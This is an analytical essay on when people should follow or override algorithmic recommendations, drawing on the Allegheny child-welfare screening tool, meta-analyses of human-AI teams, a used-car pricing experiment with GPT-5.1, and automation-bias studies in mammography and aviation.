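# Why people follow wrong algorithms and override right ones

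## Recommendations, overrides and the four possible outcomes

Many public agencies, hospitals and firms give their staff a statistical model's prediction about each case and leave the decision to the staff. The child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has worked this way since August 2016. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to screen the report in for investigation or screen it out. The worker has the caller's account, hundreds of items of administrative data about the family and, for most reports, the model's prediction as a score from 1 to 20.

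*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains where the number comes from. One model estimates the probability that the county will place a child outside the home, and another the probability that someone will call about the same child again. The software sorts each probability into one of 20 bands and displays the highest band any child on the report reaches on either model. The worker weighs the number as she sees fit, unless a child's placement score is 18 or more. The software then labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and she needs a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

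A probability becomes a recommendation only when someone chooses a cut-off, as Allegheny did at 18. *Adherence* means deciding as the model recommends, and an *override* means deciding against it. People always make the final decision, even in the mandatory cases, where an override takes two of them.

### The four outcomes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker receives 100 recommendations in a month. Eighty are right and 20 are wrong, and she overrides ten.

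| | Recommendation right (80) | Recommendation wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Worker follows it | Correct adherence: 72 | Over-reliance: 18 |
| Worker overrides it | Detrimental override: 8 | Corrective override: 2 |

*Over-reliance* is adhering to wrong recommendations. *Under-reliance* is overriding or ignoring right ones, which here means the eight detrimental overrides. *Appropriate reliance* is adhering when the model is right and overriding when it is wrong, which would leave no cases of either error. The option to override helps only if corrective overrides outnumber detrimental ones, and for this worker they don't.

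Her trouble is easier to see in rates. She overrides one wrong recommendation in ten and one right recommendation in ten. The gap between the two rates is her *error discrimination*:

P(override | wrong) − P(override | right) = 2/20 − 8/80 = 0

Her error discrimination is zero, so her ten overrides caught no more errors than ten chosen at random would be expected to catch. A colleague who overrides the same eight right recommendations but 12 of the 20 wrong ones has an error discrimination of 50 percentage points.

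The worker in the table trusts the algorithm too much in one case and too little in another, and she can easily do both on the same day, so people don't divide neatly into those who trust machines too much and those who trust them too little. In the morning, she screens in a family because the score is 19, although the caller has plainly confused them with the family next door. In the afternoon, another call scores 19, the caller sounds unsure, and she gets her supervisor to agree to screen out a child who is in real danger.

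Two tendencies may lie behind such errors. *Automation bias* is deferring to an automated system despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide the resulting errors into omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, where a person acts on a mistaken recommendation and neglects information that contradicts it. The morning's decision is a commission error. *Algorithm aversion* is preferring human judgment to a model that performs better, especially after seeing the model err.

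The table alone doesn't show which tendency was at work, or whether either was. A worker who looks hard for contrary evidence, finds none and follows a wrong score has over-relied without automation bias. The table also doesn't measure trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat reliance as something people do and trust as a state of mind that only partly guides it. A worker who has little trust in the score may still follow it because finding the supervisor takes time.

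If a worker sees the algorithm's score before making up her mind, an observer learns only her final decision and can't tell whether the score persuaded her or she would have decided the same without it. Experimenters therefore often ask for a first decision, show the advice, then ask again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

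The first decision, made before seeing the advice, splits each of the four cells in two. Some researchers then count only the cases in which that decision differed from the advice, and measure how often people abandon a wrong first answer for right advice and how often they keep a right first answer despite wrong advice. This isolates the influence of the advice much better than the plain table does. It is also somewhat less realistic, since administrative records usually hold only final decisions, and committing to an answer first may itself change how a person treats the advice.

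### When is a recommendation wrong?

Sorting cases into the table requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, which is sometimes possible. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, such as finding a fault in a machine, from prognostic tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will miss a court date. The truth is knowable in principle in diagnostic tasks, but every forecaster, human or machine, will make some mistakes in prognostic ones. The researchers add that studies of automation bias have mostly used diagnostic tasks and studies of algorithm aversion mostly prognostic ones, so part of the apparent contrast between the two literatures may come from the tasks.

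A model that gives events a 70% chance is working as it should if seven in ten of them happen. The other three forecasts will still look wrong afterwards. Scoring by outcomes counts a person who followed one of them as over-reliant, even if she had no reason to doubt it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a related objection to outcome scoring in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, which is that the same results can suggest both over-reliance and under-reliance. The worker in the table seems to over-rely on the model, because 18 of her 26 mistakes come from following it. But she also seems to under-rely on it, because she would have made only 20 mistakes if she had followed every recommendation. The same contradiction appears in published experiments.

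Their way out is to compare the person with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. They look at the cases where the person's own judgment and the model's recommendation differ, and call the share in which she goes with the model her reliance level. She over-relies if that share is higher than the ideal decision-maker's and under-relies if it is lower. Whatever she loses against the ideal then has two parts:

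- reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)
- discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

B is the person's actual performance, and R is the performance of an ideal decision-maker. Rᵐ is the best performance possible when following the model exactly as often as the person does. R₀ is the performance of the person or the model alone, whichever is better. Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

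If the framework is applied loosely to the worker above, she would have made 90 right decisions instead of 74 by overriding ten of the wrong recommendations and no others. That assumes her information was good enough to identify those ten, which it may not have been. If it was, most of her shortfall comes from which recommendations she overrides, and how many she overrides matters less. The framework also measures losses in payoffs, so choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal judgments adds almost nothing to her loss, whereas in a plain count it would be an error like any other.

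Often the outcome never becomes known. In Allegheny, a placement happens only after an investigation. If a worker screens out a report with a score of 19, no investigation follows, and unless someone calls again, no one can tell from the records whether the score was too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues got around this by using a software fault that had fed some wrong inputs to the model. They compared the score a worker saw with the score that correct inputs would have produced. A "wrong" score in their study is one where the two differ, whether or not the child was in danger. They also point out that call workers should consider more than risk. A worker may be right to override an accurate score if, for example, an investigator visited the family last week.

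In parts of medicine where no test can establish the right answer, researchers treat the judgment of a panel of specialists as correct. A doctor who overrides the model and disagrees with the panel is then counted as mistaken, even when the panel is wrong. Some kinds of advice have hardly any standard to be judged against. Ibrahim and colleagues mention life choices, creative work and ethical judgments, where over-reliance on a chatbot is harder to detect and possibly more consequential.

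### Advised people against the model alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest summary of the many experiments that do have an accepted right answer. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems. The paper's measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average performances divided by the spread among participants, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

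The combination of person and algorithm did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64). So the advice helped people, but on average it would have been better to use the stronger of the two alone. This is a demanding comparison, because the analyst can pick the stronger one after seeing the results, and a manager setting up a hotline can't. The results also varied a great deal. Among the decision tasks scored by accuracy, the combination beat both the person and the algorithm in 44% of the comparisons.

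The results differed significantly between two kinds of task. In decision tasks, where people chose among options or gave a number, the combination did worse (g = −0.27). Where people created something, such as a text or an image, it did better (g = 0.19), but that estimate rests on only 34 results and its confidence interval includes zero. Screening reports at a hotline is a decision task.

There were also signs of improvement over time. The losses were large in experiments from 2020 and 2021 (−0.56 and −0.47) and had vanished in those from 2022 and 2023 (0.01 and 0.11). In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) came close to testing whether this trend continued with newer systems, using an almost entirely new set of experiments, all on generative AI. The combination again beat people alone (g = 0.53) and again fell short of the better party (g = −0.35, from 171 results in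 54 experiments). Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the shortfall to −0.20.

For the update, AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data. Humans checked 30 papers at each stage, and Vaccaro and colleagues regard this as a sanity check, so the exact figure deserves less confidence than the earlier one. Their shared sign is harder to dismiss, because the two figures come from nearly separate bodies of work.

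A reanalysis of the original 74 papers casts doubt on how well the average applies outside the laboratory. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that the typical study ran for one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten studies gave participants that feedback. The human–AI combination did somewhat better in those ten (g = 0.12, against −0.17 without feedback), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so something else about those ten could explain the difference. Still, the pooled loss mostly describes people who had little chance to learn when their adviser was unreliable, and a call worker with years on the hotline may have had more.

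Results in the 2024 data differed most by whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did well below the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, who used the same interface and an equally accurate model on different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the model 73%, and together they scored 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the model again 73%, but together they scored 69%.

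The hotel review result is puzzling because every participant in the advised group could see the model's answer, and copying it each time would have scored 73%. The group scored four points lower. Since a review is either fake or genuine, detrimental overrides must have outnumbered corrective ones by about four in every hundred reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the model at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. Their data can't settle this hypothesis, because average scores don't show which recommendations people overrode.

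## When the option to override raises accuracy

The people who judged hotel reviews did worse than the model because they overrode more right recommendations than wrong ones. For yes-or-no decisions, overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them reverse wrong recommendations.

Let *a* be the share of the model's recommendations that are right. A person who follows all of them has an accuracy of *a*. Whenever she overrides a wrong recommendation she gains a right answer, since only one other answer exists, and whenever she overrides a right one she loses a right answer. Her accuracy is therefore:

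accuracy = a + (1 − a) × P(override | wrong) − a × P(override | right)

Overriding pays only if the gain is larger than the loss, which means:

P(override | wrong) / P(override | right) > a / (1 − a)

As the model improves, a reviewer has to be much better at catching its errors to raise accuracy, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to wrongly override. The last column below shows how well she must do to break even if she overrides one right recommendation in 20.

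| Model is right | Ratio of override rates needed | Wrong recommendations she must override |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 3 | 15% |
| 90% of the time | 9 | 45% |
| 95% of the time | 19 | 95% |

With the 95% model, she will lower accuracy if she overrides more than about 5.3% of its right recommendations, even if she catches every error.

The condition holds exactly when corrective overrides outnumber detrimental ones. An agency can check this without knowing *a*, as long as it learns how the overridden cases turned out.

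A reviewer who has some ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones can therefore still lower accuracy by overriding. If a model is right 75% of the time, and she overrides 40% of its wrong recommendations and 20% of its right ones, she gains 10 points of accuracy and loses 15, for a net loss of 5.

The required ratio can also differ between groups of cases. A model that is right 90% of the time overall may be right only half the time for families who have just moved to the county and have no records there. For those families the required ratio is 1, so overriding will raise accuracy if people override wrong predictions at even a slightly higher rate than right ones.

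### Unequal costs and more than two options

Errors are rarely equally bad, but counting right answers gives them equal weight. To account for the difference, one can multiply a/(1 − a) by the harm of overriding a right recommendation and divide by the harm of following a wrong one.

Suppose a child-welfare hotline considers leaving a child in danger ten times worse than investigating a safe family. Its model's recommendations to screen out are right 95% of the time, and its recommendations to screen in are right 60% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) If only accuracy mattered, a worker would have to override wrong "screen out" recommendations at 19 times the rate she overrides right ones to break even. But her correct overrides find children in danger, while her mistaken ones only cause needless investigations, so the required ratio drops to 1.9. For "screen in", mistaken overrides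 leave children in danger and correct ones only spare safe families an investigation, so the required ratio rises from 1.5 to 15. She should therefore override "screen out" fairly freely and "screen in" hardly ever.

This holds only if the agency hasn't already allowed for one error being more harmful than the other. If it chose a low cut-off because missing a child at risk is much worse than screening in a family unnecessarily, the recommendations already lean towards screening in, and a worker who leans further for the same reason counts that difference in harm twice.

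Overriding is harder to justify when there are more than two options, because the new answer may also be wrong. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from a model. If the model wrongly suggests dengue and the person changes the answer to influenza, the patient may actually have a cold. The change would still count as a corrective override by the usual definition. Overriding a right diagnosis, however, always produces a wrong one. If people can only guess between the two remaining diseases, half of their overrides of wrong advice will succeed. To raise accuracy with a model that is right 75% of the time, they must then override wrong advice at more than six times the rate at which they override right advice, up from three times with two options.

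### An experiment with used cars

The results published in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) allow a direct check of the condition. The researchers asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none was a professional. Each person judged 16 listings from photographs, technical specifications and the price, with advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1. Three automotive experts, who didn't see the advice, supplied the right answers. The researchers chose the listings so that the model was right on 12 of each person's 16.

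Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of the 3,840 decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%. Since 75% of the advice was right, they overrode about 28% of right recommendations (20.8/75) and 39% of wrong ones (9.7/25). They were therefore about 1.4 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice, but needed to be 3 times as likely to break even. Their accuracy was about 64%, 11 percentage points lower than if they had accepted every recommendation.

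Mishra and colleagues tested whether people choose better when they can see more of how the model reached its advice. The model assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. One group saw only the overall verdict and another saw all three. Two more groups saw the same displays with a short explanation for each verdict.

| Display | Overrode right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Accuracy |
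|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 32% | 44% | 61.8% |
| All three verdicts | 28% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 28% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All three verdicts, each explained | 23% | 35% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose by five points from the plainest display to the richest. But participants with the richest display overrode less of both the right and the wrong advice, and they did better because most of the advice was right. The explanations raised accuracy by about three points, which was statistically significant on the planned one-sided test. The extra verdicts raised it by about two points, which was not significant.

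Neither addition's effect on adherence differed detectably between right and wrong advice, so there is no sign that either helped people tell the two apart. But each person saw only four wrong recommendations, so the test could have missed a modest improvement.

Showing participants the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications changed their behaviour only when the two verdicts agreed. On those listings, participants who could see the agreement followed 80% of right advice, compared with 71% among those who couldn't. They also overrode only 25% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5%. The researchers had selected the listings so that the model was right equally often whether or not its two partial verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. It may well be evidence in ordinary life, and participants had no way of discovering that it wasn't here.

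Two features of the experiment make the 11-point shortfall less damning. Participants received a flat £2.50, so they had little reason to try hard. They also don't seem to have known how accurate the model was. Mishra and colleagues describe a tutorial and a comprehension test but never mention telling participants that the model was 75% accurate, and participants got no feedback on their answers.

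Overrides with a ratio of 1.4 raise accuracy if the model is right less than about 58% of the time, so someone who believed GPT-5.1 was a mediocre judge of car prices may have been overriding sensibly. The experiment had no group that judged the cars without advice, so it shows that people were less accurate than the model, but not whether the advice helped them.

### Overriding often and overriding well

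Suppose two reviewers, Ruth and Carl, each check 100 recommendations from a model that is right 75% of the time, and each overrides 20. Ruth overrides 15 wrong recommendations and five right ones, so she ends up with 85 right decisions. Carl overrides five wrong ones and 15 right ones, so he ends up with 65. An agency that tracks only how often its staff override recommendations would see no difference between them.

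Signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise, gives a way to separate how willing someone is to override from how well she spots errors. Suppose every recommendation causes a reviewer some amount of doubt, usually more when it is wrong, and she overrides whenever her doubt passes a certain threshold. A low threshold means that she is quick to override. Her ability to spot errors is the distance between her average doubt about wrong recommendations and her average doubt about right ones, measured in standard deviations. Psychologists call this distance d′ ("d-prime"):

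d′ = z(P(override | wrong)) − z(P(override | right))

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Carl overrides 20% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones, so his d′ is zero. Ruth's is about 1.75. For the used-car participants as a whole, d′ is −0.28 − (−0.59), or about 0.3. Someone with a d′ of 0.3 who compared a wrong recommendation with a right one would have more doubt about the wrong one 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

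The same calculation for each of the four displays gives values between 0.2 and 0.4. What the richer displays mainly changed was the threshold.

The theory also shows how often a person should override, given her ability. If the model is right 75% of the time and all errors are equally serious, someone with a d′ of 0.3 should override fewer than one recommendation in 5,000, because her doubts are almost never strong enough evidence to act on. Someone with a d′ of 1 should override about 11% of recommendations, and would be nearly three percentage points more accurate than the model. With a d′ of 2, she should override about 21% and would be 12 points more accurate.

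So the used-car participants could have gained up to 11 points just by overriding less, but that wouldn't have taken them noticeably past 75%. To do better than the model, they would have needed to get better at spotting its errors. These figures are approximate because they assume that doubts about right and wrong recommendations follow normal curves with the same spread, and because they treat 240 people as one.

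### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis sorted their 22 experiments into three conceptions of it. They counted seven that reported a benefit from an intervention, such as explanations, five that reported harm and six that found no clear effect. That tally is hard to interpret because the experiments didn't all measure the same thing.

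In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) take the simplest approach, expressing each of the four outcomes as a share of all decisions. Correct adherence plus detrimental overrides gives the model's accuracy, and correct adherence plus corrective overrides gives the final accuracy. They use these shares to show why accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether an intervention worked.

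Carl, for example, could go from 65 right decisions to about 70 by overriding half as often, even if he chose which recommendations to override as blindly as before. He could also get to 70 by catching five more errors, which would mean overriding more often. Only the second change would make him useful as a check on the model. This way of counting needs only the recommendation, the final decision and the right answer, so it suits workplaces that don't record people's first opinions.

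Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the two-step procedure and count only cases where the advice disagrees with the person's first answer. They measure two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people give up a wrong first answer for right advice, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep a right first answer despite wrong advice. Ideally, both would be 1. Someone who switches in 60% of disagreements regardless of who is right will score 0.6 and 0.4, so people show an ability to tell good advice from bad only if their two scores add up to more than 1.

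In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples had higher relative AI reliance than those whose explanations only showed which features mattered. They also had lower relative self-reliance than those who got no explanation. Together, these results suggest that the examples may have made people more willing to go along with the model, although the results come from different comparisons and both estimates are imprecise. Someone who looked only at relative AI reliance would have concluded that the examples helped.

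The ratios don't show whether the person improves on the model, because they leave out how often each kind of disagreement occurs. Suppose a reviewer scores a high 0.8 on both. In 30 cases her first answer is wrong and the advice is right, and in five her first answer is right and the advice is wrong. She switches to the advice in 24 of the 30 and keeps her answer in four of the five, so she gets 28 right, two fewer than if she had always followed the advice. In tasks with three or more options, the ratios also leave out cases in which the person and the model give different wrong answers.

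Guo and colleagues use an ideal decision-maker to measure how much anyone could gain by choosing well between the two answers, which these ratios leave out. They applied the method to an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues that used questions from the American law-school admission test. Bansal's team had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people follow the model too much. Participants did follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the model less would have helped little.

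In Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, even the ideal decision-maker barely beat the model, because the participants' own judgments added too little to the model's. An experiment with so little to gain from overriding can't show much about whether people are good at choosing when to override.

### Reasonable overrides that turn out badly

The objection to scoring by outcomes applies to overrides too. If a reviewer has good reason to think a recommendation is only 40% likely to be right and overrides it, scoring by outcomes will still count her override as detrimental four times out of ten. Guo and colleagues cite Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who argue for grading people by whether they went with whichever party was more likely to be right, rather than by the outcome.

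I think the objection is clearly correct for a single case, but it is much weaker against rates over many cases. If the reviewer's reasons are as good as she thinks, six in ten such overrides will be corrective, which is more than the half she needs. Participants in the used-car experiment made about 1,170 overrides, and only 32% were corrective. Reasonable bets that went wrong can't explain most of the rest, unless people were badly mistaken about the odds.

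A more precise reply is to compare the person with Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker. She doesn't know the outcome either, so some of her overrides also turn out badly, and the person is faulted only for doing worse than she does.

In practice, the ideal decision-maker can still benefit from hindsight. Every hotel review is unique, so the data contain no sets of identical reviews for estimating how likely the model was to be right. If the researchers simply fit the ideal decision-maker to the reviews they have, she in effect knows the answers. Guo and colleagues used this approach for their main results and acknowledge that it gives only an upper limit on what was achievable. They report that their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower limit.

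The ideal decision-maker also knows how reliable the model is, which the used-car participants apparently didn't. They would have done better to follow the advice, but that doesn't mean they were unreasonable.

### The argument against overriding

The case for simply following the model can be set out in four premises:

1. The model is right more often than the person would be on her own.
2. Her overrides track its errors too weakly to reach the required ratio.
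3. Her private information, meaning relevant facts that she has and the model lacks, doesn't make up the difference.
4. The costs of the different errors don't change the result.

If all four are true, she would decide better by always following the model.

A person who is worse than the model overall can still improve on it if she knows which few cases it gets wrong, as Ruth does. The first premise serves only to rule out a different remedy, taking away the model's advice. That would be sensible if people were better than the model on their own and its advice made them worse.

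Overrides that lower accuracy could still be worthwhile if some errors do more harm than others. The used-car participants made 2.1 detrimental overrides for every corrective one, so their overriding would have been worthwhile if following wrong advice did more than 2.1 times as much harm as overriding right advice. That is plausible for a buyer, who may mind paying too much for a car far more than passing up a fair offer. But overriding protects her from overpaying only when the model calls a price reasonable, and the published rates don't separate those overrides from the rest.

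Laboratory results are least likely to carry over to real jobs when workers have private information. The used-car participants and the model worked from the same kinds of material, so people could add little beyond what they already knew about cars. A hotline worker, by contrast, hears the caller's voice and can ask questions. If what she learns is useful, it will show up in her override rates, and the second premise may be false for her even though it is true of people in experiments. Judges' override records are a better test of this than any laboratory task.

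The used-car results support the second premise about as well as one experiment can, but how widely it holds depends on the kind of errors the model makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which follow no pattern a person could recognise, from systematic ones. If all the errors are random, nobody can pick them out, and the best policy is always to go with the person or the model, whichever is more accurate. If the errors are systematic, a person could in principle learn where the model goes wrong. The used-car participants had almost no chance to do that with 16 listings and no feedback, and a dealer who had worked with the same model for a year might be much better at it.

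## Why wrong recommendations are hard to recognise

People have the most trouble checking a recommendation when they most need it, because anyone with a good reason to doubt it usually knows enough to decide without the model. A doctor who can see that a shadow on a mammogram is harmless can reject a false cancer warning, but she could also have cleared the patient unaided. If she can't tell what the shadow is, she needs help but can't judge whether the model's advice is right.

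Some wrong recommendations are easy to recognise, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Someone who is stuck on a crossword clue often recognises the solution as soon as she hears it. Few people could work out which two numbers multiply to 8,633, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 and 97 do. But to check a model's verdict on whether a hotel review is fake, people can only judge the review again, with the same unreliable skills.

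### What hides an error

A wrong recommendation usually looks like a right one. A risk score of 19 looks the same whether the data behind it were good or bad. Language models produce fabrications in the same fluent and often confident prose as facts, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, and readers may mistake the fluency for reliability. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a consultant surgeon contrasts AI with junior doctors, whose mistakes tend to show in a skipped examination or an uncertain voice. Of the 22 health professionals in that study, 17 worried about confident AI errors, though their worry is not a measure of how often such errors happen.

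Checking also takes time and attention. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises earlier research in which automation bias grew as advice became more complex to verify. But people may skip even an easy check. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a chatbot had made up, which a search of any legal database would have revealed.

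Skipping checks can be sensible when errors are rare. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a three-minute check catches 80% of its errors. A reviewer who checks everything will find, on average, one error in every 25 cases, or one every 75 minutes. If the model improves to 99%, she will find one in every 125 cases, which takes more than six hours. A long run of right answers is real evidence that errors are rare, but a reviewer who relaxes because of it is less likely to notice the next mistake.

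Even a reviewer who does check has to decide whether to believe the model or herself, and she may misjudge her own competence. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers rated brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to harmless features. When the falsely marked scans were shown without those marks, inexperienced readers called them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, as often as very experienced readers did. With the marks, the inexperienced readers did so in only seven of 30, while the very experienced readers stayed at 19. The inexperienced readers had judged these scans as well as the very experienced ones, but they didn't stand by their judgment. The groups are tiny, so the exact figures mean little.

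Skill doesn't always protect people from wrong recommendations, though. Skilled people are right more often on their own, so they have more correct judgments that a wrong recommendation can change. Andrey Povyakalo's team, cited by Roy and colleagues, studied an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers detected by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best.

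### A flight simulator with a faulty aid

Researchers usually study these failures by planting errors in the advice and counting how often people follow them. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes one such experiment, with 80 students and a basic flight simulator. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what is evidently the same experiment.

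The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a set of gauges and a map. During the session, 100 events required their attention. Half the students also had an automated aid, which announced events and displayed what to do about them. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

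Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave a false directive, students followed it 65% of the time, although the correct reading was on the same screen. There is no comparable figure for students without the aid, because they had no directives to follow.

The errors weren't hard to see for anyone who looked. The students also underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its directives were right when 94% were. Those who said that the aid let them offload responsibility followed more false directives (a correlation of 0.66), though they may have said this because they had already relied on it.

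Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a study in which professional pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false engine-fire message. They had five other indicators to check, and the researchers had reminded them of this beforehand, but nearly all of them shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

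Over all 100 events, the students with the aid averaged 88.7 correct responses in Skitka's report, and those without it averaged 83.7. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that the unaided group did better, which fits the 12 events on which the aid failed. On those events, the aided students gave about six fewer correct responses than the unaided students, but they gave about 11 more on the 88 events the aid handled properly. Always following the aid would have produced 88 correct responses, so any checking the aided students did added less than one on average.

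Skitka's next experiment, with 144 students, tested several ways to make people look at the gauges. Three of them made no detectable difference to the number of false directives students followed: working in pairs, being told to verify every directive, and seeing the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced that number from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but students missed just as many unannounced events.

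### Wrong advice to doctors and teachers

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a rating that the researchers presented as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

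The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating. The group sizes come from RSNA's press release on the study, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The last column is an estimate, calculated as the average of the other two weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions.

| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | All 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
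| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. Only the very experienced group, whose members averaged more than 15 years of practice, did slightly better. All three groups rejected nearly a fifth of the right suggestions.

The radiologists in the experiment never read mammograms without suggestions, so it can't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. The inexperienced radiologists' 60-point drop combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read than the rest.

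In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases alone, then read them again six weeks later with commercial AI software. The software had missed 14 of the cancers. The median reader caught 71% of these alone but only 39% with the software.

Readers did better when they saw the software's false alarms, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. On 14 healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 21% when reading alone and 39% when they could see the marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases, which had three false marks with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it when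 reading alone, but only two did with the software. The low scores may have reassured them.

Both changes would also follow if the readers had become less willing to recall patients in the second round. The study can't exclude this because the software always came second. Eye-tracking modestly supports the idea that readers searched less carefully. On the missed cancers, their gaze settled 0.44 times per second with the software and 0.47 times without it, but this difference seems too small to explain a 32-point drop on its own.

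In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from deliberately biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients just because they were 80 or older, lowered it by 11.3 points. The clinicians knew enough to diagnose most such patients on their own, but many didn't use that knowledge when shown a wrong prediction.

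People might follow wrong advice because it comes from a machine, or they might follow any advice that seems competent. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) distinguished between these explanations by asking education experts to correct deliberately wrong scores on student work, each randomly attributed to a person or an AI system. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the score was attributed to AI rather than a person. When the score was too lenient, the attribution made no detectable difference.

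The experiment compared two labels on the same wrong score, so it doesn't show how far the score, under either label, moved the experts from the mark they would have given unaided. The mixed result also doesn't fit easily with an earlier experiment by Susanne Gaube's team, which Roy and colleagues describe. In that experiment, clinicians received advice written by people, some of it labelled as coming from AI, and inaccurate advice lowered their accuracy whatever its supposed source. An AI label may make wrong advice more influential in some circumstances, but people also follow wrong advice from other people.

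The share of planted errors in these studies is usually much higher than a hospital would tolerate, so the studies are a poor guide to how often automation bias causes harm in practice. But they don't necessarily exaggerate how readily people follow any given error, because someone who has seen 12 bad suggestions in 40 has more reason to be suspicious than someone who sees one a month.

### Why explanations can make errors more convincing

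Showing people the reasons for a recommendation may not help them recognise when it is wrong. Gagan Bansal's team tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), using reviews and the law-school admission questions mentioned earlier. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. The richer displays in the used-car experiment had much the same effect.

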